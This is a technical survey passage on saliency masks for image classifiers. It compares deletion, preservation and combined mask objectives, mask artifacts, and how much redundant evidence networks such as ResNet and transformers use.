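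Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images, which shouldn't remove the evidence for the object, and filled the gaps in several ways. ResNet gave the correct class a much higher probability when a generative model filled the gaps than when they were filled with the average colour, blur or random colours. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the simpler fillings looking unlike natural images. If so, a preservation mask may have to keep extra pixels to make up for an unnatural background.

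The replacement may also carry information. FGVis uses plain grey partly for this reason. Its developers measured how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using entropy, which reaches 6.91 when all classes are equally likely. For ResNet50, entropy averaged 0.67 on ordinary images, 3.22 on blurred ones and 5.09 on grey. The network still favors some classes over others when an image is heavily blurred.

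In *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) chose deletion for mammograms because preservation would have required generating most of a breast around a small lesion. Their classifier, a MobileNet, separates healthy scans from scans with a mass. They trained a second network on healthy scans to fill holes with plausible tissue, then searched for the smallest region whose replacement makes a scan look healthy. They argue that this avoids the implausible anatomy and adversarial artifacts that come from filling large areas irrelevant to the classifier.

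They checked the filling by measuring AUC, which is 1 when a classifier ranks every scan with a mass above every healthy one and 0.5 when it ranks at random. The AUC was 0.89 on the original scans and 0.88 after they replaced healthy tissue, so the filling alone had little effect. It fell to 0.83 after they replaced tissue inside the masses. The resulting masks covered 2% of the breast on average and were closer to the annotated masses than those from two standard saliency methods. Since they didn't test preservation, these results support deletion as a workable choice but don't show that it is the better one.

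### How an artifact can satisfy each objective

A mask can lower the class score without hiding the object. Fong and Vedaldi show this for two images that GoogLeNet originally classified with high confidence. In one, the optimized mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In the other, which used a constant colour as the replacement, it added sharp shapes to the sky and left the pole in place. Both masks succeeded at the deletion game because the network no longer recognized the images. Blur makes these artifacts harder to create because it can't easily produce sharp contrasts. To discourage them further, Fong and Vedaldi use the smoothness penalty, a coarse grid, and slight shifts of the image and mask relative to each other during optimization.

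Softmax makes deletion especially easy to satisfy this way. If $z_c$ is the class score before the softmax and $z_k$ are the scores of the other classes, then

$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\ne c} e^{z_k-z_c}}.$$

One other logit exceeding $z_c$ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ is enough to push $p_c$ below 0.1. Raising $p_c$ above 0.9 requires the sum of $e^{z_j - z_c}$ over all other classes $j$ to be below $1/9$. If there are 1,000 classes and the other 999 are tied, $z_c$ must exceed each of their logits by about 9.1.

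Chang and colleagues also argue, without the arithmetic, that a deletion mask can succeed by adding evidence for any of the 999 other classes, while a preservation mask has to support one particular class. Fong and colleagues' objectives use the score before the softmax, so raising another class's score doesn't help to meet them.

Deletion can also work by damaging a feature, which usually takes fewer pixels than covering it. Without added noise, Qi and colleagues' mask for a daddy longlegs, a long-legged arachnid, highlighted only pieces of the legs. They suggest that breaking each leg may have been enough to lower the network's confidence. Creating a leg where there was none would require many pixels to line up correctly.

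In a related test on VGG19 with full-resolution masks, Qi and colleagues removed the smoothness penalty. The deletion score improved slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031 (lower is better), but the insertion score fell from 0.52 to 0.37. Removing the highlighted pixels still suppressed the class just as well, but showing them supported it much less.

The preservation objective can also produce artifacts. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a test on 1,000 ImageNet images that the classifier had recognized with at least 99.5% confidence. Starting from an empty image, the optimizer searched for a mask that would make the network predict its least likely class, such as a limousine for a picture of a lizard. It found one for every image on all four networks tested.

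This test was deliberately easy, with no area penalty and a separate mask value for every pixel and colour channel. A 224 by 224 image therefore has 150,528 mask values, compared with 784 on Fong and Vedaldi's grid. Supplying a false feature is harder than breaking a real one, but it isn't hard when the optimizer can adjust that many values.

FGVis prevents most of this by comparing the network's internal activity on the original and edited images. It blocks any gradient that would activate a neuron more strongly than the original image did. With this defence, the optimizer produced the false class for at most 0.2% of images on any of the four networks.

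### Direct comparisons

In their supplement, Fong and Vedaldi compare the two objectives on a dozen ImageNet images and judge the deletion maps to be better by eye. They explain that deletion always has some evidence to remove, but preservation may be unable to raise the score without creating artifacts if the original score is already low. A few of their preservation masks were also unstable because the optimization didn't converge. Both points are reasonable, but the problem with low scores applies mainly to images that are difficult to classify.

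The FGVis paper also favors deletion. On GoogLeNet, deletion gave the most detailed and visually pleasing maps and usually needed the fewest steps. The paper also reports that deletion maps are sparser, based on visual inspection rather than measured areas. It explains that changing the output requires suppressing only a small part of the image, for example to turn one breed of dog into another, while producing a given output requires enough evidence for that class.

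FGVis gives similar maps from intact and empty starts, which seems to contradict the example with two copies, where deletion succeeds from one start and fails from the other. One possible reason for the difference is that FGVis repeats the search with smaller and smaller area weights until the predicted class changes, and each reduction shrinks the region where the search gets stuck. Another is that most ImageNet photographs may not contain two interchangeable copies.

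Chang and colleagues reached the opposite preference. They optimized both objectives for ResNet with two kinds of filling, the average colour and a generative model, and saw more artifacts in the deletion maps, especially with the average colour. They used preservation for the rest of their experiments, including their comparison of all six fillings, so those results can't show whether a better filling would have rescued deletion. (Anyone reimplementing the method should also note that the area penalties in the printed loss functions appear to be swapped. With 1 meaning "keep", the deletion loss as printed penalizes the pixels it keeps.)

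These three judgments can be reconciled fairly easily. Deletion produced the most artifacts when the deleted pixels were replaced with a constant colour, which Fong and Vedaldi had already identified as risky and replaced with blur. FGVis also uses a constant colour, but its defence blocks most of the new features that could raise another class's score. Fong and Vedaldi's main complaint about preservation concerns images with low scores, while Chang and colleagues' comparison used only correctly classified images. Deletion probably works well when something prevents artifacts, and preservation when the classifier recognizes the image.

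The clearest numbers come from time series. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, generated 1,000 artificial series with three features and 200 time steps. At each step, one of two features determines the label and the third is always irrelevant, so the correct explanation is known. Enguehard trained a small recurrent network to predict the label, then optimized a mask together with a second network that generates the replacement. The results are averages over five runs:

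| Objective | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 0.885 | 0.781 |
| Deletion | 0.346 | 0.863 |

Precision is the fraction of the marked input that is relevant, and recall is the fraction of the relevant input that the mask marks. Both are averages over a range of cut-offs. Since exactly one of the three features matters at each step, marking everything would give a precision of about 0.333. The deletion masks' precision was barely higher, so their higher recall probably comes from marking far too much.

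The difference is large, but the two objectives weren't exact opposites. Enguehard considered the usual deletion loss hard to optimize because it requires a prediction far from the original without defining "far". The experiment instead used a version that pulls the prediction towards the network's prediction for an input of zeros. Enguehard suggests that this less direct goal may explain the poor result.

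The penalty weights may matter as well. Multiplying the weight on the mask by ten lowered the precision of preservation from 0.89 to 0.30, and dividing the weight by ten lowered precision to 0.63. A weight that suits preservation may not suit deletion. The experiment also excludes repeated evidence by design, so it can't show how either objective handles two seals.

### Which region is smaller?

For the two seals, the deletion region was much larger than the preservation region, whereas with FGVis it was usually smaller. Three differences between the experiments could explain this, but neither experiment isolates any of them, so the explanations below are inferences.

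The most obvious factor is repeated evidence. The photograph with two seals has a second source of evidence to remove, which a photograph of one dog may lack.

The thresholds also differ. Fong and Vedaldi's optimizer, which produced the seal masks, keeps lowering the target class's probability as long as the reduction outweighs the penalty for the extra area. For deletion, FGVis stops lowering the area weight once the predicted class changes. If another breed of dog is a close second, a small edit can change the prediction while the original breed still has a substantial probability. For preservation, FGVis stops once the target class has the highest probability, so both objectives depend on whether that class ranks first. As in the "any $k$ of $n$" cases, an image that loses its top class easily should then have a small deletion region and a large preservation region.

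The last difference is mask resolution. A cell in Fong and Vedaldi's grid covers 8 by 8 pixels, and smoothing spreads it further, so their masks hide whole patches. FGVis can change single pixels, and most of the pixels it marks lie along the edges of objects. Cutting through an outline takes few pixels, but keeping an object recognizable on a grey background probably takes more of the outline. Very fine masks should therefore make deletion regions smaller relative to preservation regions, but they may do so by breaking features rather than by finding a small area that contains all the evidence.

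A claim that deletion masks are larger or smaller than preservation masks is incomplete without the images, thresholds and mask resolution it applies to.

### Preservation as the default

Fong and colleagues made preservation the default in their 2019 work on fixed-area masks. They start with everything preserved and work mostly on VGG16. The area constraint prevents the search from staying at the intact image, which removes one way deletion can get stuck.

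Fixing the mask's area doesn't solve the problem of repeated evidence. Suppose the fixed area allows deletion to remove only one of two copies. Removing either copy completely leaves the score at 1, but half-removing both lowers it to 0.75. The area constraint also pushes mask values towards 0 or 1, which discourages partial removal of both copies, the only way to lower the score in this example.

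For the porcupine image, Fong and colleagues plot two curves against the area of the mask. The first shows the score when only the selected region is visible, and the second shows the score when only that region is blurred. The first curve is already above the whole image's score at the 15% mentioned earlier. On the second, blurring about 20% of the image lowers the score to roughly that of a completely blurred image.

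Both curves appear to use the same preservation masks. If so, optimizing the masks only to keep the score high also found a region whose removal makes the score collapse. For this porcupine, that region is about a fifth of the image. In a picture with two equally recognizable porcupines, the preservation curve should still rise early, but the deletion curve should stay high until the masks are large enough to cover both animals.

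## How much redundant evidence do real image classifiers use?

A photograph of two porcupines contains repeated evidence, but a particular classifier may use only one of the animals. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) use a thought experiment in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* to distinguish redundancy in the picture from redundancy in the model. Suppose every image in a data set consists of two identical halves, left and right. A classifier that uses only the left half is then as accurate as one that uses only the right, and a mask for each classifier marks a region in the half it uses.

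Żołna and colleagues want masks that show everything any classifier could use, so they count the missing half as a fault. But each mask is correct as an explanation of one classifier, because replacing the other half wouldn't change that classifier's score.

A third classifier might accept evidence from either half. Its preservation mask could be identical to that of the classifier that uses only the left half, but its deletion mask has to cover evidence in both halves. Repetition in the image therefore creates a gap between a classifier's preservation and deletion masks only if the classifier uses that repetition.

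The example is deliberately extreme. Żołna and colleagues think that two equally good classifiers are unlikely to use entirely separate pixels when the image isn't made of two copies of the same picture.

### Counting sufficient regions

While developing I-GOS, a group at Oregon State University saw signs of redundancy in real photographs. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) describes images, including one of a school bus, in which a small patch was enough to classify the object, yet the classifier stayed confident when that patch was removed.

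To find out how common redundant evidence is, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for several regions per image instead of optimizing one mask. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid and set the patches outside a candidate region to zero. A region was sufficient if it kept the class probability at 90% or more of its value for the whole image. It also had to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it was sufficient.

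The beam search builds several candidate regions in parallel. It starts with the patches that an ordinary heatmap ranks highest, adds one patch at a time, and keeps only the highest-scoring candidates after each step (15 in the widest search).

The experiment used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with VGG as the classifier. About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, which is a fifth of the picture. Heatmaps from I-GOS and from Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based method, produced a sufficient region that small for only about 50% of the images. I-GOS optimizes for deletion rather than for finding small sufficient regions, which may partly explain its lower figure.

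The number of regions depends on how much they may overlap:

| Sufficient regions found | No shared patches | At most one shared patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% |

18% of images had between two and five regions with no patch in common, and 31% had between two and five regions that shared at most one patch. The table omits the remaining 3% of images in the first case and 10% in the second, some of which may have had more than five regions.

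Shitole and colleagues also report an average of about two regions per image without overlap and five when regions may share one patch. These averages don't fit the table. The same statistics give two as the most common number without overlap, but the table shows a single region for 79% of images. The table is probably more reliable, since Li later put the share of images with more than one region at about 30% if regions may share a patch.

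The counts are also probably too low. Searching with a beam width of 3 found several non-overlapping regions in 13% of images, and a width of 15 found them in 18%, so a wider search might find more. The search also starts from a heatmap, so it is likely to miss regions that the heatmap ranks low.

### The count depends on the definition

In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) reran the beam search on ResNet-50 and compared it with their own method, MULTEX. MULTEX ranks pixels by their estimated causal influence. It places circular windows on the image, rather than using a fixed grid, and grows or moves each one until the classifier gives the visible part the same top label as the whole image. It then removes the pixels that aren't needed to keep that label.

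The shares for ResNet-50 below come from adding up their counts for 3,923 ImageNet images:

| Search and classifier | What a region has to preserve | Images with several non-overlapping regions |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, VGG | 90% of the original probability | 18% |
| Beam search, ResNet-50 | 90% of the original probability | 30% |
| MULTEX, ResNet-50 | 90% of the original probability, and the top label | 48% |
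| MULTEX, ResNet-50 | the top label | 92% |

The last two rows use the same method, classifier and images. Dropping the probability requirement nearly doubles the share, because the class can still rank first for a region when its probability is much lower than for the whole image.

MULTEX found more regions than the beam search even under the stricter rule. Its regions each cover about 8% of the image, compared with 14% for the beam search, so more of them fit without overlapping. But MULTEX can select individual pixels, so some of the extra regions may be artifacts, like the false limousine in the FGVis test.

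Chockler and colleagues object that the beam search accepts a region even if another class scores higher on it. At the usual 90% threshold, this makes little difference on ImageNet, where the original class ranked first in 94% of cases.

Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, also require only that the top label stay the same. Their method finds one sufficient region, removes it from the image, and repeats this until the classifier no longer gives the rest of the image its original label. In a photograph that ResNet-101 labels "Egyptian cat", it found six separate regions. One contained the right eye and part of the striped face, another the left ear, and another the stripes on the body. Replacing all six changed the label to a kind of butterfly.

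The six regions together are therefore a destroying region, though a smaller one may exist. If the score is monotone on this image, every deletion mask that changes the label must delete part of all six, while a preservation mask could show just an ear.

ResNet-101 was also more accurate on images with more regions. It correctly classified 54% of the ImageNet validation images with one region, 81% of those with two, and 94% of those with ten or more. Differences between the images alone could explain this. Among images labeled "pizza", those with more than five regions included typical pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings, while those with one included plain pizzas and things that weren't pizza.

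In a second comparison, Kawano and colleagues counted regions in the same 1,000 images for a range of convolutional networks and transformers, which use attention to relate parts of an image. Models with more regions per image were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This is better evidence of redundancy in the models, although it doesn't show that redundancy causes the accuracy. The counts shouldn't be taken literally, because dividing the image more finely during the search raises them for every model.

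### Any of several parts, or many parts together

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, compared 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet images. They found sufficient regions using the same grid and 90% threshold, with a beam width of 5, but blurred the rest of the image. They then removed patches from each region one at a time, as long as the remaining patches kept at least half of the original probability, and called the resulting subsets *sub-explanations*.

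The results suggest two kinds of behaviour. A *disjunctive* network needs only one of several small combinations of patches, but its confidence falls sharply when that combination loses a patch. A *compositional* network builds its confidence from many patches together, and losing some of them lowers it only slightly.

| Network | Sufficient regions per image | Patches per region | Sub-explanations per image |
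|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

ResNet50-C2 is a ResNet50 trained with more modern data augmentation. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers. Swin-T and DeiT-S are transformers. The distilled DeiT-S learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, which made it much more disjunctive.

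For the two masks, disjunctive behaviour predicts the same wide gap as repeated evidence, with a small preservation mask and a large deletion mask.

Compositional networks are closer to the earlier example of ten parts that each add 0.1 to the score, where the two regions contained nine and ten parts. Their preservation and deletion masks should therefore both be large and similar in size. A classifier that needs every part would instead have a large preservation mask and a small deletion mask, but it would also have almost no sub-explanations, unlike a compositional network. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure smallest destroying regions, so neither prediction has been checked against their networks.

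The gap depends on how much the sufficient regions overlap as well as how many there are. If every sufficient region includes the same patch of a bird's head, the deletion mask can be that single patch, however many regions there are. The regions in this study overlap. On one image, the distilled DeiT-S had 50 of them on a grid of only 49 patches. Because of this overlap, these counts can't be compared with the shares of non-overlapping regions above.

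Jiang and colleagues trained variants of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T to find out what makes a network compositional. Reducing the area of the image that each unit covers cut the number of sub-explanations by about 40%. Switching from layer normalization to batch normalization then cut it by almost 80%, from 3,090 to 673 for ConvNeXt-T and from 4,276 to 943 for Swin-T. Both kinds of normalization rescale a network's internal activity, but batch normalization treats each feature channel separately, which may allow a few strong channels to dominate the prediction. The activity that Jiang and colleagues measured fits this explanation. The choice between convolution and attention therefore seems to affect compositionality less than the choice of normalization.

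The size of the difference depends heavily on the replacement. With grey instead of blur, the number of sub-explanations fell from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet50. Swin-T therefore had about six times as many as ResNet50, down from 24 times as many with blur. Swin-T's sufficient regions also shrank to an average of 7.0 patches, smaller than ResNet50's 7.7, whereas with blur they were larger than ResNet50's.

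A few images probably account for much of Swin-T's average as well. Nine regions of eight patches have only about 2,300 smaller subsets in total, so an average of 7,268 must come largely from images with bigger regions, unless the method counts some subsets more than once.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a test like the thought experiment with two halves. They made a saliency map with one network, revealed the highest-ranked pixels to another, and measured the insertion score, rescaled so that 0 corresponds to a blurred image and 1 to the network's average confidence on full images. VGG19 scored 0.94 with its own maps and 0.65 with ConvNeXt-T's, while ConvNeXt-T scored 0.95 with its own and 0.82 with VGG19's. The two networks share much of their evidence, but ConvNeXt-T seems able to use parts of the picture that are less useful to VGG19.

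All the networks in these counts date from 2022 or earlier. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies the beam search to irregular image segments, but again for ResNet-50. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) reports that different architectures often rely on different sufficient evidence. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the counts for current vision models or for vision-language models.

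### What a single preservation mask hides

ResNet50 labels one photograph of a tennis player "racket", and Chockler and colleagues found three separate regions that each keep this label. Two include part of the racket and give the label a probability of about 0.23 each. The third shows part of the player's shorts and gives it a slightly higher probability, 0.25.

A preservation mask that showed only the racket would be accurate, but it would hide that the classifier can reach the same label without the racket. A deletion mask might cover both the racket and the shorts, but it wouldn't show whether the shorts are enough on their own or only add a little to the score.

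Shitole and colleagues designed *structured attention graphs* to show these alternatives. The top of the graph shows three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each region branches into versions with one patch removed, labeled with the classifier's confidence, and the branching continues until the confidence drops below 40%.

One graph shows that VGG labeled a photograph of the seashore "shopping cart" because it mistook a fence for a cart. The fence and its reflection together gave a confidence of over 83%, the fence alone gave 52%, and the reflection alone wasn't enough.

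Sixty engineering students answered ten questions each in a test of whether the graphs help. Each question showed two partly covered versions of an image and asked which would get the higher score. Students who saw the graphs answered 8.6 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.4 for those who saw I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 for those who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guessing would give an average of 5.

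The advantage is large, but the test favored the graphs because they list scores for partly covered images, which is very close to the information needed to answer the questions. According to Li, the study also used images with multiple explanations, so the benefit is probably smaller for images with only one.

The extra information takes time to read. Li reports that students spent 70% longer with the graphs than with heatmaps. With an earlier version, they spent 140% longer than with no explanation and did no better. Adding interactive highlighting, which linked each question to similar parts of the graph, improved their results. Computing a graph with the widest beam also took about 38 seconds per image, compared with four to five for a heatmap.

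Listing every minimal sufficient region is impractical for some images. Chockler and colleagues prove that an image with $n$ parts can have as many as $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ such regions, or about $6 \times 10^{13}$ for a grid of 49 patches. Showing only three keeps the graph readable but leaves out half of the regions for an image like the Egyptian cat.

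## What does a mask optimized for both goals at once return?

Dabkowski and Gal optimized a single mask for both goals instead of showing several regions. They wanted the most informative explanation possible, and reasoned that this required a region that works as both an SSR and an SDR.

### The four-term loss

The mask $m$ selects one region, which appears in two edited images. One image keeps the region and replaces everything else. The other replaces the region and keeps everything else, the *remainder*. The loss is

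$$L(m) = \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2 A(m) - \log f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)) + \lambda_3 f_c(\Phi(x_0;1-m))^{\lambda_4}.$$

$\mathrm{TV}(m)$ is the smoothness penalty, here the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values. $A(m)$ is the average mask value, or the fraction of the image that the mask selects. The logarithm penalizes a low score for the kept region, and the last term penalizes a high score for the remainder.

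For ImageNet, Dabkowski and Gal give the weights as $\lambda_1=10$, $\lambda_2=0.001$ and $\lambda_3=5$, with a power of $\lambda_4=0.3$. The two score terms then have these values:

| Class score | Cost if the kept region has this score | Cost if the remainder has this score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 4.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.06 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.51 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.26 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.63 |

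Suppose a photograph shows two seals, and the classifier gives "seal" a score of 0.9 if either is visible and 0.01 if neither is. With a mask over one seal, the kept region adds 0.11 to the loss and the remainder adds 4.84. Extending the mask to the second seal lowers the remainder's term by about 3.6, to 1.26. If that seal fills 20% of the image, the extra area adds only 0.0002, so the loss is much lower when the mask includes both seals.

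The power matters most when the remainder's score is already low. Lowering that score from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the remainder term by 1.4, but would reduce it by only 0.25 with a power of 1. The term's slope with respect to the probability $p$ is $1.5\,p^{-0.7}$, which is 1.6 at $p=0.9$ and 38 at $p=0.01$. With a power of 1, the slope would be 5 everywhere.

The softmax cancels part of this effect, because a probability near zero barely responds to changes in the class's logit. The slope with respect to the logit is $1.5\,p^{0.3}(1-p)$, which still shrinks to zero with $p$, but slowly. At $p=0.01$ it is 0.37, compared with 0.05 for a power of 1. Gradient descent can therefore keep removing traces of the object after the classifier has mostly stopped recognizing it. Dabkowski and Gal recommend a power below 1 for this purpose and suggest 0.2 as an example.

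### The printed weights look wrong

With these weights, the best mask would usually select the whole image. Such a mask has no smoothness penalty, an area penalty of 0.001, and a remainder that contains only the replacement. A smaller mask can reduce the area penalty by at most 0.001, but its outline adds a large smoothness penalty. Even a gradual fade from 0 to 1 across a 224 by 224 image has a smoothness penalty of about 10, twice the highest possible penalty for the remainder. Averaging the smoothness term over the pixels wouldn't help much, because only the area term penalizes selecting everything.

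The masks in the paper fit closely around objects, so the experiments probably used weights other than those listed. The paper may list the smoothness and area weights in the wrong order. If so, the area weight would be 10, and covering the second seal would add 2 to the loss instead of 0.0002. That is still less than the 3.6 it removes, and covering a second copy would reduce the loss until the copy filled about 36% of the image. The loss is therefore lower with both seals covered under either area weight.

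### A network that predicts the mask

Optimizing this loss separately for each image usually takes more than 100 steps, and Dabkowski and Gal found that the masks overfit to the image. They instead trained a second network to predict the mask in one pass. It takes an image and a class, reduces the image to a coarse grid of features, suppresses grid positions that don't match the class, and then enlarges the result into a mask. A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet extracts the features, and its weights stay fixed.

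Dabkowski and Gal trained one masking network for each classifier, on 250,000 images. Once trained, a network can process more than 100 images per second. A masking network could still learn to produce artifacts, but they argue that this is harder when the same network has to make masks for every image.

Two details of the training matter for what the masks show:

- **Random replacements.** Each time the training procedure edits an image, it picks a new replacement. Half the time this is a strong blur, and otherwise it is a random colour with noise. A mask that works only because a green patch resembles grass will fail with most other colours.
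- **False labels.** When the class was always the correct one, the network ignored it and marked the dominant object. Dabkowski and Gal therefore supply a false class 30% of the time and apply only the area penalty, which is lowest for an empty mask.

The false labels make the masks specific to a class, but the loss for a false label doesn't include the classifier's score. Suppose the classifier mistakes a fence for a shopping cart, as VGG did in the seashore photograph. With "shopping cart" as a false label, training would favor an empty mask even though the fence raises the score. The masking network may therefore explain mistakes less reliably than it explains correct predictions.

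### Localization results

In 2017, Dabkowski and Gal tested the masks by drawing the tightest box around each one and comparing it with boxes drawn by people. A box counts as correct if its overlap with a human-drawn box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. The masking network for ResNet-50 had an error rate of 36.7%. For GoogLeNet the error rate was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's deletion masks and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre of the image.

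The improvement over the deletion masks can't be credited to the combined objective alone, because the method also introduced random replacements and the masking network. The test can also penalize the coverage that the loss encourages. For example, if two seals of equal size lie side by side without overlapping, a box around both is at least twice as large as the box around either, so the test counts it as an error.

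They also proposed a measure that crops the image to the box and compares the size of the crop with the classifier's score for it. The masking network for GoogLeNet scored 0.318 (lower is better), close to the 0.284 for boxes drawn by people. This measure checks only how well the region sustains the classifier's score on its own, and neither test checks whether removing the region destroys the score.

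### The fixed-area hybrid

Fong and colleagues (2019) give a version of the combined objective without an area weight. Among all smooth masks of a fixed area, it looks for the one that maximizes

$$f_c(\Phi(x_0;m)) - f_c(\Phi(x_0;1-m)),$$

where $f_c$ is the score before the softmax. The difference is large when the selected region scores high and the remainder scores low.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi used this hybrid only for a sanity check, in which they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the masks changed. *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* reports that the masks began to look random once this reached the later convolutional layers. This shows that the masks depend on what the classifier has learned, but not whether the hybrid is better than preservation. They kept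 preservation for their other image masks, for locating objects, and for finding important channels inside the network.

If the score depends only on the total weight of the visible parts, the same mask is optimal for both preservation and deletion at any fixed area. That mask is also optimal for the hybrid objective, so optimizing for both goals can produce a different mask only when parts interact.

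### Solving the small cases

The artificial cases from earlier show what an ideal combined mask would select. The score is again 0 or 1, and the combined region is the smallest one that is both sufficient and destroying:

| Visible parts that are enough | SSR size | SDR size | Combined region |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$ | 1 | 2 | $\{a,b\}$ |
| $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 1 | $\{a,b\}$ |
| any 3 of 10 | 3 | 8 | any 8 parts |
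| any 8 of 10 | 8 | 3 | any 8 parts |
| $a$ and $b$, or $c$ and $d$ | 2 | 2 | any 3 parts |

With two copies, keeping one sustains the score, but deleting it leaves the other, so the combined region needs both. If any $k$ of $n$ parts are enough to sustain the score, the region needs at least $k$ parts to sustain it when kept and at least $n-k+1$ to destroy it when deleted. Its size is therefore the larger of $k$ and $n-k+1$.

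With two pairs, a region is sufficient if it contains one complete pair, and destroying if it contains at least one part of each pair. Either goal alone takes two parts, but meeting both takes three. If each pair is the head and body of one animal, the mask shows one whole animal and the head or body of the other.

The combined region therefore covers all the repeated evidence when each copy is enough by itself, but not always. When any three of ten equal parts are enough, it selects eight and leaves out two that are just as useful, and there are 45 equally good ways to choose the eight.

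The fixed-area hybrid also needs enough area to meet both goals. If there are two copies and the mask has room for only one, selecting either copy gives a difference of $1-1=0$. With the continuous score from the optimization example, selecting half of each also gives 0, so the result depends on the starting mask and the optimizer. A low difference between the two scores is a sign that either no mask of that area meets both goals or the optimizer failed to find one that does.

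### Bounds on the size

A region that meets both goals can never be smaller than the larger of the SSR and the SDR. Call the region $B$. Since $B$ is sufficient, it is at least as large as the smallest sufficient region. Since it is also destroying, it is at least as large as the smallest destroying region. So

$$|B| \ge \max(|\text{SSR}|,\,|\text{SDR}|).$$

This holds even if the score isn't monotone or the two goals have different thresholds, as long as the combined objective uses those same thresholds.

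Under monotonicity, the union of an SSR and an SDR is sufficient because it contains the SSR, and destroying because it contains the SDR. The two regions share at least one part, so the smallest combined region has at most $|\text{SSR}|+|\text{SDR}|-1$ parts. The example with two pairs reaches this limit, since $2+2-1=3$.

In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024) prove that a region within these bounds exists. They assume that a solution to either goal alone still meets that goal when parts are added to it, which is a weaker assumption than monotonicity for every region. They also show that if one solution contains the other, the larger one meets both goals.

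These bounds limit how much a combined mask can add. If the SSR is a small part of a seal's face and the SDR covers both animals, the combined region is at least as large as an ideal deletion mask and at most slightly larger. If the SDR includes that part of the face, the deletion mask is itself a combined mask.

### Combined regions on real images

Bharti and colleagues tested this on brain scans, using a classifier that detects bleeding. For a region $S$, they minimize

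$$\alpha\,|v(N)-v(S)| + (1-\alpha)\,|v(N\setminus S)-v(\emptyset)|,$$

together with penalties for area and roughness. The weight $\alpha$ is 1 for preservation, 0 for deletion and 0.5 for the combined objective. If this expression equals 0.05 at $\alpha=0.5$, each of the two differences is at most 0.1.

In the scans shown, the preservation masks marked one or two of the bleeds but never all. The deletion masks marked at least part of every bleed, and in some scans the combined mask was nearly identical to the deletion mask. This is the pattern to expect from the examples with repeated evidence. Across 20 scans, the combined masks met both goals but were larger.

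The deletion goal was easy to meet in one respect, because the score only has to match that of a fully replaced image, which here is the average training scan. The classifier gives that scan a probability of about 0.64 for bleeding. Replacing all the bleeds in one patient's scan lowered the prediction to the same 0.64, which meets the goal even though the classifier still rates bleeding as more likely than not.

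In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler define a *complete explanation* as a set of pixels that keeps the original top label when shown alone, changes it when removed, and contains no smaller set that does both. To find one, they rank the pixels by estimated causal influence and add them in that order until both conditions hold. This method is approximate, so a smaller complete explanation may exist.

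One photograph of a washbasin shows how far the regions can differ. ResNet50 gives the washbasin label a confidence of 0.6 on the whole image. A very small region on its own keeps the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger region on its own raises the confidence to about 0.76, and it also meets the deletion goal, since removing it changes the label to "toilet seat".

Across three classifiers and three data sets, the sufficient regions covered about 4% of the image on average. A stricter kind of complete explanation, which also has to match the original confidence, covered about 53%. That figure overstates how much of the image is needed to meet both goals, because some of the pixels only adjust the confidence. For the washbasin, matching the original confidence of 0.6 required adding pixels that lowered the confidence, until the region filled 82% of the image.

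The deletion goal can also be too easy to meet if it requires only a new top label. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, removing the selected pixels changes the label to "guenon", another monkey. Kelly and Chockler conclude that the classifier uses the muzzle to tell the two apart. The selected region may therefore leave out much of the evidence that the animal is a monkey. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the same kind of complete explanation to medical images, where a similar question arises about which other diagnosis the classifier gives the remaining pixels.

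### What the combination gains and loses

The combined objective also rules out some misleading deletion masks. In the earlier example with a distraction, removing only the context $c$ destroys the score, but $c$ alone can't sustain it. The smallest region that meets both goals is $\{a\}$, the actual evidence. An artifact that only damages the prediction also fails the preservation goal.

The objective can also be easier to optimize. With two copies and the score $f=1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$, the difference between the selected region and the remainder is

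$$f(m)-f(1-m) = m_1+m_2-1.$$

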